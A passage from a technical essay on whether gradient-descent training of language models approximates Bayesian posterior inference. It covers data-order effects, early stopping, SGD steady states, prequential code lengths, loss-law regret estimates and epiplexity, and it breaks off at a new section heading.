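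Models also carry information about when they learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a weighted sum of a language model's activations can indicate how recently training covered the material. If the training order was unrelated to the content, a posterior draw made without regard to order couldn't contain this information.

Many developers already use recency by saving their best data for the end of pretraining, as the developers of Soofi S did when they changed its mixture. Under an exact posterior for exchangeable documents, the order would make no difference. Bergsma and colleagues tested placement with a 610-million-parameter model and 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of which came from a mixture rich in program code. For each learning rate schedule, they trained ten models, each of which received the code mixture in a different tenth of the run. The loss on new code was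 lowest when the mixture coincided with the dip in the retention curve, and this placement also worked better than spreading the mixture evenly over the run.

In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the code mixture worked best just before the drop rather than at the end. The same explanation fits a result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Ending training with school mathematics examples helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the larger model was trained on these examples for only about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero.

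Deliberate placement also weakens the suggestion that data order could supply the randomness of a posterior draw. A random order gives every document the same chance of coming late, whereas developers who choose the order favour the same documents in every run. A Bayesian could imitate this by counting those documents more than once, but the result would be the posterior for a different dataset.

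### A Bayesian who expects the source to change

Forgetting is sometimes the correct Bayesian behaviour. If the mean of a source drifts, old observations are poor evidence about its present value. Once uncertainty about the mean has settled to a constant level, the constant-step learner is the exact Bayesian solution for a mean that takes a random step after each observation. A learning rate of 0.01 is right if the typical step is about 1% of the standard deviation of the noise. Ollivier makes the same point about networks, where fading memory is equivalent to assuming that the weights change randomly, with a covariance proportional to the current posterior covariance.

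This is a reasonable defence when the training mixture changes and developers care most about the final one. But the retention curves came from shuffled data, whose source stayed the same throughout. A Bayesian who knew this would weight all the batches equally. The speed of forgetting also varied with settings unrelated to changes in the source, such as the learning rate and batch size.

Drift also can't explain why the last batches sometimes have less influence than slightly earlier ones. In the mean example, a Bayesian learner never gives a newer observation less weight than an equally noisy older one, whatever drift it expects. But when the learning rate fell to zero, the retention curves of Bergsma and colleagues rose again near the end.

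Expecting drift, even where justified, changes the prior's role in the posterior picture. Where the data are informative, the starting distribution soon has almost no influence, as with the 0.004% in the mean example. Where the data are uninformative, the posterior keeps spreading out from the starting distribution as the assumed changes accumulate, so predictions about underdetermined behaviour would depend on the assumed drift as well as on the distribution of initial weights.

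## What stopping before convergence does to the comparison

The result of gradient descent depends on when it stops, whereas a given prior and dataset determine the same posterior however long the calculation takes. Even when the data come from a fixed source in random order, a run that stops early may end with weights far from any region of high posterior probability.

### How far pretraining stops short

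The clearest evidence that training stops before convergence comes from repeated data. Chai and Xiong trained models that gained almost as much from a second pass over the same text as from fresh text, so the models were still well short of convergence after one pass.

The public evidence for leading models is less direct. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. The losses are given as log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later, unnamed model.

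In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of the evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

GPT-4 was therefore at least 0.15 nats per token above the loss that a language model can attain on this code. This gap doesn't show that its training run was unfinished, because a larger network, a better optimizer or a better data mixture could reach a lower loss even if GPT-4's run had converged. A run is unfinished if more steps on the same data would still lower the same network's loss. Only such a run counts against the posterior picture, because a posterior is defined for a given network and dataset.

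OpenAI's record mixes these possibilities, and what is known about its history points mostly to better recipes. A forum comment, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), attributes the sudden drop to two years of accumulated research and a delayed increase in scale. Raschka wanted to see the losses plotted against training compute, and notes that some gains may come from choosing how much code to include in the training data. The measurements are also open to doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort losses per token. The Anthropic loss curve released in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also falls over time, but it too compares successive models and not the last stages of a single run. The repeated-data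 experiments are better evidence of non-convergence, although they used small models.

### Early stopping in linear regression

In linear regression, we can calculate exactly what stopping early does. Suppose the outputs are a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ². The squared-error loss then splits into independent directions in weight space, each with its own curvature μ. A direction has high curvature if the inputs vary a lot along it.

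Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, study gradient descent on the full dataset with very small steps, starting from zero. Let T be the training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Along a direction with curvature μ, the run has by then covered a share

1 − exp(−μT)

of the distance to the best-fitting weight. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, and its solution is the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. With penalty strength 1/T, it covers

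μ / (μ + 1/T)

of the distance. With n examples, this strength corresponds to a prior variance of σ²T/n for each weight.

The posterior also specifies how much the weights should vary around the mean. To compare this with gradient descent, suppose many runs start from random draws from the same prior, train on the same data, and stop at time T. The last two columns show how much of the prior's standard deviation remains.

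| μT | Share learned, stopped run | Share learned, posterior mean | Spread remaining, stopped runs | Spread remaining, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.91 | 0.00005 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

An early-stopped run and the posterior mean both learn steep directions first and leave flat ones almost untouched, so early stopping behaves like a prior. The transition between learned and unlearned directions is sharper for the stopped run, which has almost completely learned a steep direction where the posterior mean still falls 9% short.

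The spread differs much more. In steep directions, the stopped runs all end up at nearly the same point, whereas posterior draws would still vary by 30% of the prior's width. A stopped run in this example is therefore closer to a posterior mean than to a posterior draw. In flat directions, stopped runs and posterior draws both keep nearly all of the starting spread. This partly supports the posterior picture where it is most useful, since the training data barely constrain the flat directions.

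The difference in the shares has a limited effect on accuracy. Ali and colleagues prove that, for every stopping time and any true weights, the stopped run's expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with strength 1/T. In each direction, the stopped run learns more of the true weight than ridge regression does. It also absorbs at most 1.30 times as much noise, so its squared error from noise is at most 1.69 times as large.

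For predictions on new inputs, they prove the same bound only on average over true weights drawn from a prior that treats all directions alike. With the best stopping time and the best penalty, the ratio of the two average errors lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the lowest errors of the two methods differed by 0.4%.

Early stopping is even exactly Bayesian in this setting, in the sense that the stopped run equals the posterior mean for some Gaussian prior. The variance of that prior along a direction with curvature μ is

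(σ²/n) × (exp(μT) − 1) / μ.

At μT = 0.1 this variance is 1.05 times that of the matching ridge prior, but at μT = 10 it is about 2,200 times as large. The prior implied by stopping therefore barely restrains steep directions, and it loosens as training continues. It also depends on the inputs, through their curvatures, so a Bayesian would have to look at the inputs before choosing it. For a language model, the inputs are the training text, so a prior of this kind could not describe beliefs held before seeing any data.

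### What changes in a single pass

Ali and colleagues analyse repeated gradient descent on a full dataset, without minibatch noise. Yan and colleagues get broadly similar results for regression with a single pass and a suitably falling learning rate.

One pass over n examples in batches of B takes n/B steps, so with a constant learning rate η the training time is T = ηn/B. If we ignore the minibatch noise, the matching prior variance is σ²T/n = σ²η/B, which doesn't depend on the amount of data. For plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of a million tokens, and σ² set to 1 as a stand-in for the log loss, the matching prior has a standard deviation of about 0.0003. A typical distribution of initial weights has a standard deviation of 0.02, which is some sixty times wider. In this example, stopping after one pass acts like a prior centred on the starting weights but much narrower than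 the initialization distribution, which the posterior picture uses as its prior.

Weight decay complicates matters again, because it pulls every direction towards zero at a minimum speed. If we treat AdamW's rescaling of the gradients as fixed and write δ for the decay coefficient, the share learned from a zero start becomes

μ / (μ + δ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + δ)T)),

where μ is now the rescaled curvature. The learning rates of Olmo 3 7B add up to T ≈ 230 over its 1.41 million steps. With the usual δ of 0.1, the exponent is at least 23 in size for every direction, so the second factor is practically 1. A linear model trained with these settings would converge, and weight decay would determine what it left unlearned.

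If real networks behaved like linear regression with fixed inputs, they would settle within a few of AdamW's memory lengths, each about 33,000 steps at Olmo's peak learning rate. If the loss keeps falling for much longer than that, the cause must be something the linear model leaves out. One candidate is the declining learning rate, which reduces the noise in the weights. The other is that deep networks keep learning new features.

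### Why the result doesn't carry over to deep networks

A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices together and has no nonlinear units. It can compute only linear functions, but each layer's gradient depends on the other layers, so its training is nonlinear. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the network learns to imitate a fixed matrix. That matrix breaks down into separate features, each with a strength s. Under suitable starting conditions, the amount w that a two-layer network has learned of a feature follows

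dw/dt = 2(s − w)w.

The factor w makes growth slow at first, because a layer gets almost no gradient while the other layer's weights for that feature are near zero. Growth then speeds up before leveling off at w = s. Strong features start growing quickly earlier, and the loss can plateau between these periods of rapid growth.

If two features have strengths 1 and 0.5 and the inputs vary equally in every direction, a one-layer network has the same curvature for both. It therefore learns them at the same rate, and by time 4.5 it has learned 99% of each. In a two-layer network where both features start at w = 0.001, the strong one is 89% complete by then and the weak one only 15%. If the weak feature starts at 0.1 instead, it is 96% complete by then, ahead of the strong one.

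No prior of the kind that worked for regression can reproduce this, because that prior depended only on the inputs and the stopping time. In this case the inputs do not distinguish the two features, and the amount learned depends on the target function and the starting weights. With plenty of nearly noise-free data, a posterior would contain both features almost in full, but a network stopped at time 4.5 may lack one of them because it started learning that feature late, even if the data show it clearly.

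Corlouer and colleagues analyse SGD with a fresh batch at every step, as in single-pass training. The noise made the network take longer to learn a feature but did not change the order in which it learned them. Their exact solution requires small initial weights in a special arrangement, though in their experiments the main results held approximately without that arrangement. Transformers differ from this model in much more than their starting weights, so it cannot predict which features a language model will lack when training ends. It does show that the link between curvature and learning order can fail in a network with only two layers.

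### What SGD would settle into

Some researchers ignore the path SGD takes and ask how the weights would be distributed if it ran for a very long time. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* lists the usual conditions under which this equilibrium distribution is a tempered posterior, including uniform gradient noise, small steps, and minibatches much smaller than the dataset. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power, as if the dataset had more or fewer examples than it does.

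*Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* fits the mean and spread of a bell curve to 200 numbers as a small example. In theory, SGD with learning rate η and batch size B has a temperature of η/(2B), while the posterior's is 1/n, so the two agree when η = 2B/n. At that learning rate, the simulated weights closely followed the posterior.

Even in this favourable case, the theory predicts some mismatch. When the model contains the true source, gradient noise is proportional to curvature. The extra noise in steep directions exactly offsets the stronger pull towards the minimum, so SGD should vary equally in all directions, while the posterior should be narrower in steep ones. The two weights in the example have curvatures of 1 and 2, so SGD's predicted standard deviation for the second is about 1.4 times too large to match the posterior.

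A much larger problem for pretraining is the time needed. The simulation took 200,000 steps with batches of 10, or 10,000 passes over the data. At the learning rate that matches the temperatures, a single pass lasts for a training time of

T = (2B/n) × (n/B) = 2,

whatever the size of the dataset. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 would need about 50 passes just to cover 63% of the distance to its optimum. A higher learning rate shortens the wait but also raises the temperature. Pretraining doesn't hold the temperature constant in any case. When the developers of Soofi S lowered the learning rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, the corresponding temperature for plain SGD would have fallen a hundredfold, and slow directions would have had little time to adjust.

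The bell-curve model also has a single, well-defined optimum, unlike a neural network. The same tutorial repeats the exercise with a mixture of two bell curves, in which many settings of the weights give almost the same distribution. The variances predicted by the steady-state theory were about ten times too large after 15,000 passes and pointed in the wrong directions. SGD still loosely resembled the posterior, in that its average position was closer to the posterior mean than to the best-fitting weights.

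### A posterior limited by where SGD can go

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to extend the steady-state account to networks with many equivalent weight settings. They treat SGD late in training as a particle diffusing through porous rock. They describe its movement with two quantities, the learning coefficient λ and the spectral dimension d_s, which measures how quickly SGD spreads through the good weight settings it can reach.

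In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. In their theory, it grows as

t^(d_s / 2λ),

and since d_s is at most λ, the movement is never faster than ordinary diffusion and usually slower. For a language model with one million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, they measured an exponent of 0.33. Doubling the training time would then increase the distance by only 26%. Image classifiers barely moved, with exponents of 0.004 or less.

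If SGD reaches a steady state in some region, its distribution there is proportional to exp(−L/D), where L is the training loss and D is an effective diffusion rate that depends on λ and d_s. A posterior with a flat prior is proportional to exp(−nL). SGD therefore samples a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on how accessible the region is. Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that this explains the match Mingard and colleagues found in small classifiers.

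The result depends on strong conditions: a long run, large batches, a small learning rate, a roughly constant λ across the region, and a steady state. The theory doesn't cover Adam, which can have several spectral dimensions during training. The language models in the experiments had converged before the researchers continued training them on their original data. The match with the posterior comes from small, fully connected networks trained on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. In that experiment, SGD and the approximate posterior favoured different groups of solutions, but they agreed almost perfectly once the researchers corrected for temperature. The researchers chose the correction's adjustable length scale by comparing the theory with the observed SGD distribution, so the close agreement is partly a result of fitting.

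If unfinished runs did resemble tempered posteriors, the argument that trillions of tokens overwhelm the prior would no longer apply to them. In the eight-billion-parameter example, nearly all of the ordinary posterior lies within 0.006 nats per token of the lowest training loss the network can reach. Suppose a run stops 0.05 nats per token above that minimum. In a tempered posterior that counts the data as n′ tokens, the average excess loss is about λ/n′, where λ is at most 4 billion. To match the run's excess of 0.05, n′ could be at most about 80 billion, although the run saw 15 trillion tokens. The prior would then have at least about 190 times as much influence relative to the data as in the ordinary posterior.

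However, the steady-state formula doesn't specify which prior that would be. Once the process has settled, its distribution no longer depends on where it started, except through the region it settled in. Hennick and De Baerdemacker therefore multiply by an arbitrary prior when they convert their distribution into a posterior. Stopping early preserves traces of the initial weights but leaves no time for the noise to sample from the likelihood. The posterior picture requires both the influence of the initial weights and sampling from the likelihood, but in these results the two occur under incompatible conditions.

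### Where SGD gets stuck

Singular learning theory predicts that with enough data, the posterior concentrates on the most degenerate of the equally good solutions, those with the lowest λ. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* uses models with only one or two weights to test whether SGD also ends up at these solutions.

In some cases SGD moved towards the more degenerate solution, which is where the posterior concentrates. When one minimum was sharp and the other degenerate, SGD escaped from the sharp one at a steady rate if the learning rate was high enough. In a two-weight model, all the points along a line had the lowest loss, and one of them was more degenerate than the rest. As long as the loss rose quadratically on either side of the line, minibatch noise kept pushing the weights off it, and each time the gradient brought them back slightly closer to the more degenerate point.

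When the loss was instead flatter than quadratic on both sides of the line, the runs stayed wherever they reached the line, although no barrier separated them from the special point. The posterior still concentrated on that point as the amount of data grew. Similarly, no run escaped from one degenerate minimum to a more degenerate one during the simulations, even with momentum.

In these models, gradient noise near a minimum is proportional to the curvature. Where the loss is flat, both the gradient and the noise disappear, so nothing moves the weights. The posterior gives more probability to flat regions because they contain many good settings, whereas SGD may stay in a flat region simply because it cannot leave, and may never reach a flatter one nearby. Both lead to flat solutions, so finding a trained network in a flat region is weak evidence that training sampled from a posterior. The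 models are tiny and linear in their inputs. According to the study, large language models also aren't usually trained to convergence, so they may never reach minima of this kind.

### Directions that only look flat

Singular learning theory requires exactly flat directions, but an informal proposal would apply its ideas directly to unfinished runs. A real run has limited steps and noisy gradients, so it can't distinguish parameter settings with nearly equal losses. Almost flat directions might then act like exactly flat ones. The network would have fewer effective parameters, and the volume of nearly equivalent settings would influence which solution training finds. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses SGD on exactly flat sets at small learning rates, and leaves open whether a broader notion of singularity could explain SGD's behaviour among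 near-minimizers.

Linear regression makes the effect of a limited number of steps precise. Adding up the learned shares 1 − exp(−μT) over all directions gives an effective number of parameters. If a model has a billion weights and the i-th direction has curvature μ = 1/i², the sum is close to √(πT), so at T = 10,000 the run has in effect fitted only about 177 parameters. Ridge regression with the matching penalty has about 157. Training four times as long roughly doubles both numbers. Early stopping limits complexity here even though no direction is exactly flat.

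The idea works less well for gradient noise, which would have to spread the weights across the region it prevents the optimizer from resolving. In regression, noise is weakest in the flattest directions. Along a direction with μT = 0.1, the noise from a single pass gives the weights only about 1% of the variance they would have under a posterior with a flat prior. Most of the variation there has to come from the initial weights, and strong or long-lasting weight decay removes that variation.

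In deep networks, a direction can also look flat only because training hasn't reached it yet. In the two-layer example, the weak feature at w = 0.001 initially lowers the loss by only 0.0005 per unit of training time, yet learning it completely would lower the loss by 0.125. If flatness were measured only by what the optimizer can detect, the feature would look irrelevant and its absence would count as simplicity. With enough data, however, a posterior would give almost no probability to networks without the feature.

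## Learning curves as code lengths

A network that learns a feature late has a higher loss on every token the feature would have helped to predict. In a single pass, the sum of the losses on all tokens has an exact Bayesian counterpart, the negative log marginal likelihood of the data. Comparing the two totals doesn't require the run to converge, so it avoids the main difficulty of early stopping.

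### One-step losses and the probability of the data

A Bayesian who reads a text token by token predicts each one with the model average given everything read so far. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these n predictions is the probability of the whole text, so

Σ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = −log ∫ p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The integral is the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the prior. Its negative log is the free energy of the whole weight space.

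In the example with two letter models, the Bayesian gives the letters A, A, A, A, B probabilities of 0.53, 0.55, 0.57, 0.59 and 0.37. The five losses add up to 3.32 nats, which equals −ln(0.9 × 0.031 + 0.1 × 0.082). The tilted model alone has a total loss of 2.50. The difference, about 0.8 nats, is the Bayesian's regret, the extra loss from not knowing in advance which model fits best. It can't exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30, because the model average includes the tilted model with a prior weight of 0.1. In general, a Bayesian's regret relative to any one model is at most the negative log of that model's prior probability.

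Single-pass training produces the same kind of total, which can also be read as the length of a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical untrained networks, training programs and random seeds. The sender encodes the first batch using the network's predictions, which takes −log₂ p bits for data to which the network assigns probability p. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train on it and use their updated networks for the next one. At the end the receiver has the data and the trained network, although the sender never sent any weights. This method is called prequential coding, short for predictive sequential coding. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits its basic principle to work that Dawid published in 1984.

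Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured such code lengths for image labels. They periodically retrained each network on all the labels sent so far, then used it to encode the next block. The best network reduced the code length for the 60,000 labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 199,000 bits to 4,100. For CIFAR-10, the total fell from 166,000 bits to 45,300. Under the textbook rule that learning d parameters from n examples adds (d/2) log n bits, even 10,000 parameters would add 79,000 bits on MNIST, so the parameter count is a poor guide to how many bits it takes to learn a network.

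Blier and Ollivier also tried an approximate Bayesian method that fits a bell curve to each weight. Its codes were much longer, at 22,200 bits for the digits and 89,000 for CIFAR-10. The approximation adds its own error to the Bayesian total, so this result doesn't show that gradient descent beats exact Bayesian inference. But Blier and Ollivier leave open the possibility that the exact total is also longer than the prequential one. A Bayesian achieves the lowest expected total only for data drawn from the prior, so gradient descent could do better on real data if the prior fits that data poorly.

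For linear models and infinitely wide networks, gradient descent can estimate the Bayesian total. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) draw a model at random from the prior, train it to convergence on the first i − 1 examples, record its loss on example i, and repeat for every i. Each loss comes from a single posterior draw, which has a higher expected loss than the model average. In the letter example, single draws would have an expected total of 3.48 nats instead of 3.32. In the textbook case with d well-determined parameters, a draw has twice the excess loss of the model average, so the regret doubles from (d/2) log n to d log n.

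Lyle and colleagues offer a conjecture about ordinary networks trained with SGD, and support it with experiments in which the sum of training losses predicted final test accuracy. They interpret a high marginal likelihood as fast learning. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports an objection by Lotfi and colleagues that a model can take more steps to converge and still have the higher marginal likelihood if its first predictions are better. This is possible because the sum of losses is the area under the whole learning curve, including its start.

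### The regret of a language model

Loss laws make it possible to estimate this area for language models. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final losses of more than 400 training runs with the formula

L(d, n) = E + A/d^α + B/n^β.

E is the loss that remains even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the cost of having only d parameters, and the third is the cost of having only n tokens. The third term therefore estimates how far a network is above the loss it would reach with unlimited data. Adding it up over a whole pass gives a regret of about

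B n^(1−β) / (1 − β).

With the published constants B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, the total for 15 trillion tokens is 1.7 × 10¹² nats, about 14 times the ceiling of 1.2 × 10¹¹ nats for a Bayesian with 8 billion parameters.

Those constants turned out to be inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a published plot and repeated the fit. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 and that their fitting program had stopped too early. The unrounded exponent lowers the total to 1.5 × 10¹² nats. The new fit, with B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, lowers it to 7.5 × 10¹¹, about six times the ceiling. The new fit is more credible because it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues found by two other methods, while the original constants imply about 70.

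The ratio between the estimated regret and the Bayesian ceiling depends strongly on how many tokens there are per parameter.

| Parameters and training tokens | Bayesian ceiling in nats | Regret in nats, new fit | Regret ÷ ceiling, new fit | Regret ÷ ceiling, original fit, unrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 15 trillion | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 6 | 13 |
| 1 billion, 500 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 6 | 10 |
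| 8 billion, 500 billion | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 9.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The first row relies heavily on extrapolation, because the runs behind the fit used at most 500 billion tokens and about nine-tenths of the estimated regret comes after that point. The second row is within the fitted range of both model size and data, and its excess is similar. For Chinchilla, the ceiling is several times the estimated regret, so the comparison shows an excess only if λ is far below d/2.

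### Whether a Bayesian could learn as slowly

The gap for the 8-billion-parameter model could be smaller than calculated, for several reasons. One is that the calculation joins the final losses of separate runs, each with a learning rate schedule suited to its length. A single long run has a higher loss midway, while its learning rate is still high, so its actual regret would be larger than the estimate.

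Another is that λ log n leaves out terms that can grow with the number of parameters. But if the prior gives every setting of the 16-bit weights the same probability, the earlier count of settings limits the regret to 8.9 × 10¹⁰ nats, whatever the value of λ. The regret could be higher under a Gaussian prior if the best weights were far from zero. But to close the gap under the new fit, the extra regret would have to average 78 nats per weight, so the weights would typically have to be about 12 standard deviations from the centre of the prior.

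The model average is also a demanding standard. A sequence of posterior draws would have up to twice its regret in the textbook case, so using the draws as the standard could reduce the ratio from six to about three. Errors in the fit matter for a ratio that small. Changing β by its standard error of 0.02, with B held fixed, would change the total regret by a factor of about 1.8. Errors in B and β partly cancel within the range of the data, but they cancel less when the fit is extrapolated far beyond it. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the starting points in the standard fitting procedure as entirely heuristic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on balancing parameters and tokens, but that advice doesn't determine the total regret.

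The regret also depends on the loss the network would reach with unlimited data, which nobody has observed. If the curve flattened earlier than the law predicts, the regret would be smaller.

Finally, a Bayesian learner's loss can also fall as a power law. Suppose a text mentions countless facts, and the k-th most common one appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5. After n mentions, the chance that the next one concerns a new fact falls roughly as n^(−1/3). No learner can predict an arbitrary fact before seeing it, so even an ideal Bayesian's excess loss would fall this slowly. Hutter showed in 2021 that certain kinds of data produce power-law learning curves. The slope of a loss curve is therefore not evidence against Bayesian learning. The area under the curve can be evidence, because a network of fixed size can store only so many facts, which limits the total excess loss that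 a Bayesian with an even-handed prior can incur while learning them.

If the loss laws hold, small models trained on very many tokens learn less from each token than an exact Bayesian with the same architecture would. The new fit puts the network 0.03 nats per token above its limit after the 15 trillion tokens, whereas the Bayesian formula gives at most 0.0003. This agrees with the large benefit of a second pass over the same text, which an efficient learner would not need.

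### Learners with limited computation

The exact Bayesian in this comparison has unlimited computing power, which may explain much of the difference. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for learners with a time limit. They consider every program P that can generate data and calculate their probabilities within the limit, and select the one that minimizes

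|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the expected code length of the dataset X under that program. For the selected program, the first term is the epiplexity of X, the amount of structure that such a learner can extract, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the learner.

A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string, shows why the time limit matters. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and describe the string by the one that produced it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers with realistic time limits, the string has nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

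They also trained transformers on cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly change according to a simple rule. The transformers had to predict the row after 48 steps. They learned one rule quickly and completely, made no progress on a second, and improved slowly on a third throughout training. The third rule had by far the highest epiplexity. All three rules have about equally short programs, so a prior based only on program length would not distinguish them.

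More computation can even reduce epiplexity. On the third rule, networks with little compute learned a growing set of recurring patterns. Beyond a certain compute budget, a network that could work through the intermediate steps did better, probably by learning the short rule itself. The estimated epiplexity then dropped abruptly.

Limited computation also makes total loss depend on the order of information within each training example, which is separate from the order of the examples. By the chain rule, an exact Bayesian has the same total loss whether each record of a chess game lists the moves before the final board or the board before the moves. Finzi and colleagues found that transformers had a higher loss when the board came first, because they had to work backwards from it to the moves. These transformers also extracted more structure, and after further training they evaluated chess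 positions more accurately. The two orders worked equally well on chess puzzles.

### Estimating how much a network has learned

The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. For a loss law of the form above, this area is β times the regret. The estimate can be far too high. In the 8-billion-parameter example, the new fit gives an area of 2.7 × 10¹¹ nats, or 49 bits per parameter, although each weight occupies only 16 bits.

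Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the estimate isn't rigorous. First, it subtracts the code length of the data under the final network from the code length of the data and network together. Both are only upper limits on the shortest possible descriptions, so their difference need not be an upper or lower limit on the network's shortest description. Second, even a valid subtraction would show only that a short program for the network exists, and that program might take far too long to run.

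*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial proof for networks that nearly fit their training data. It shows that their expected area is at least as large as the information the trained weights contain about the training labels. The paper measures that information relative to the distribution of weights that the training procedure would produce if the labels varied, so it does not use the initialization prior directly. Across 540 image classifiers, the area correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. The proof fails when networks underfit, and three underfitted classifiers in a second experiment had negative areas. Language models never come close to fitting their text exactly, and the paper leaves large-scale pretraining as an open question.

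A more reliable method leaves the randomness of the training text out of the code length. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) train a student network on its own samples, which are selected by a teacher network trained on real data. Sender and receiver share the student's random seed, so the sender only has to send the index of each chosen sample. The receiver can then repeat the student's training without the teacher.

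If the teacher gives A a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.5, encoding a particular A with the student's predictions takes 1 bit. Choosing a random letter with the teacher's probabilities takes about 0.28 bits, plus an overhead that becomes negligible in large batches. The 0.28 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which measures how much their predictions differ. The sum of these divergences over training is approximately the length of the student's code.

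Qiu and colleagues obtained codes of about 1 bit per parameter for language models trained near the Chinchilla ratio, well below the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found networks could store. At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes, so more parameters need not mean a more complex function. However, the code describes a student that imitates the teacher, not the exact network trained on the real text.

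Finzi and colleagues used this method to compare kinds of data, training models of up to 160 million parameters on at most 5 billion tokens. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random. The simpler area estimate was usually several times larger but ranked datasets similarly.

The estimates are somewhat useful for choosing training data. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a search for programs that generate useful synthetic data for pretraining. Models trained on data with higher estimated epiplexity generally predicted ordinary text better later, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity. The final loss on the synthetic data had almost no predictive value. Epiplexity was less useful for choosing between programs from the same search. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation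 for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes estimating epiplexity from a separate loss law for each kind of data. High epiplexity means only that there is much to learn from the data, which may not help with a particular task.

### Simplicity as speed of learning

The same area under the curve gives a definition of simplicity that doesn't require a prior over weights. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) call a model simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The cost of a model is the total excess loss before the network has learned it. Their theory predicts that a network trained on N examples will use the model with the lowest value of

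learning cost + N × excess loss per example.

This resembles the free energy, with the number of bits needed to learn a rule in place of λ log n. Suppose a network can classify pictures by colour or by shape. The colour rule takes 500 bits to learn and leaves an excess loss of 0.5 bits per picture, while the shape rule takes 4,500 bits and leaves 0.1. The total code lengths are equal at 10,000 pictures, so the network should rely on colour below that number and on shape above it.

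Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue. In other versions, small watermarks were a very accurate clue, but the network had to memorize many patterns to use them. They estimated the code length for each clue by training networks on data in which they had shuffled all the other clues. They then trained new networks on the original mixture and recorded the dataset size at which the preferred clue changed. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

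More data didn't always lead networks to the more reliable rule. As expected, they first switched from using colour to using the shape of the digit. But with enough examples they switched from shape to the watermarks, which would mislead them if the link between watermark and label changed. The transitions were also more gradual than the theory predicts, because networks combined several clues near the point of change.

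These results support a trade-off between simplicity and fit, which is also central to the posterior picture, but they don't show that simple models fill the most weight space. The researchers measured learning cost with the same kind of network whose choices they wanted to predict, so the cost reflects the optimizer and starting weights as well as the architecture. The two-layer linear network discussed earlier finished learning a weak feature before a strong one because the weak feature had a head start. That head start alone would have lowered the weak feature's learning cost.

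For underdetermined behaviour, all candidates have the same excess loss, so more data of the same kind can't change which one is preferred. The theory then favours whichever behaviour the network learns from the fewest examples. In a language model, which behaviour that is depends on what the model has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn later, so a rule that an untrained network needs many examples to learn may take a pretrained one only a few.

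## Whether training runs are draws from a distribution of solutions

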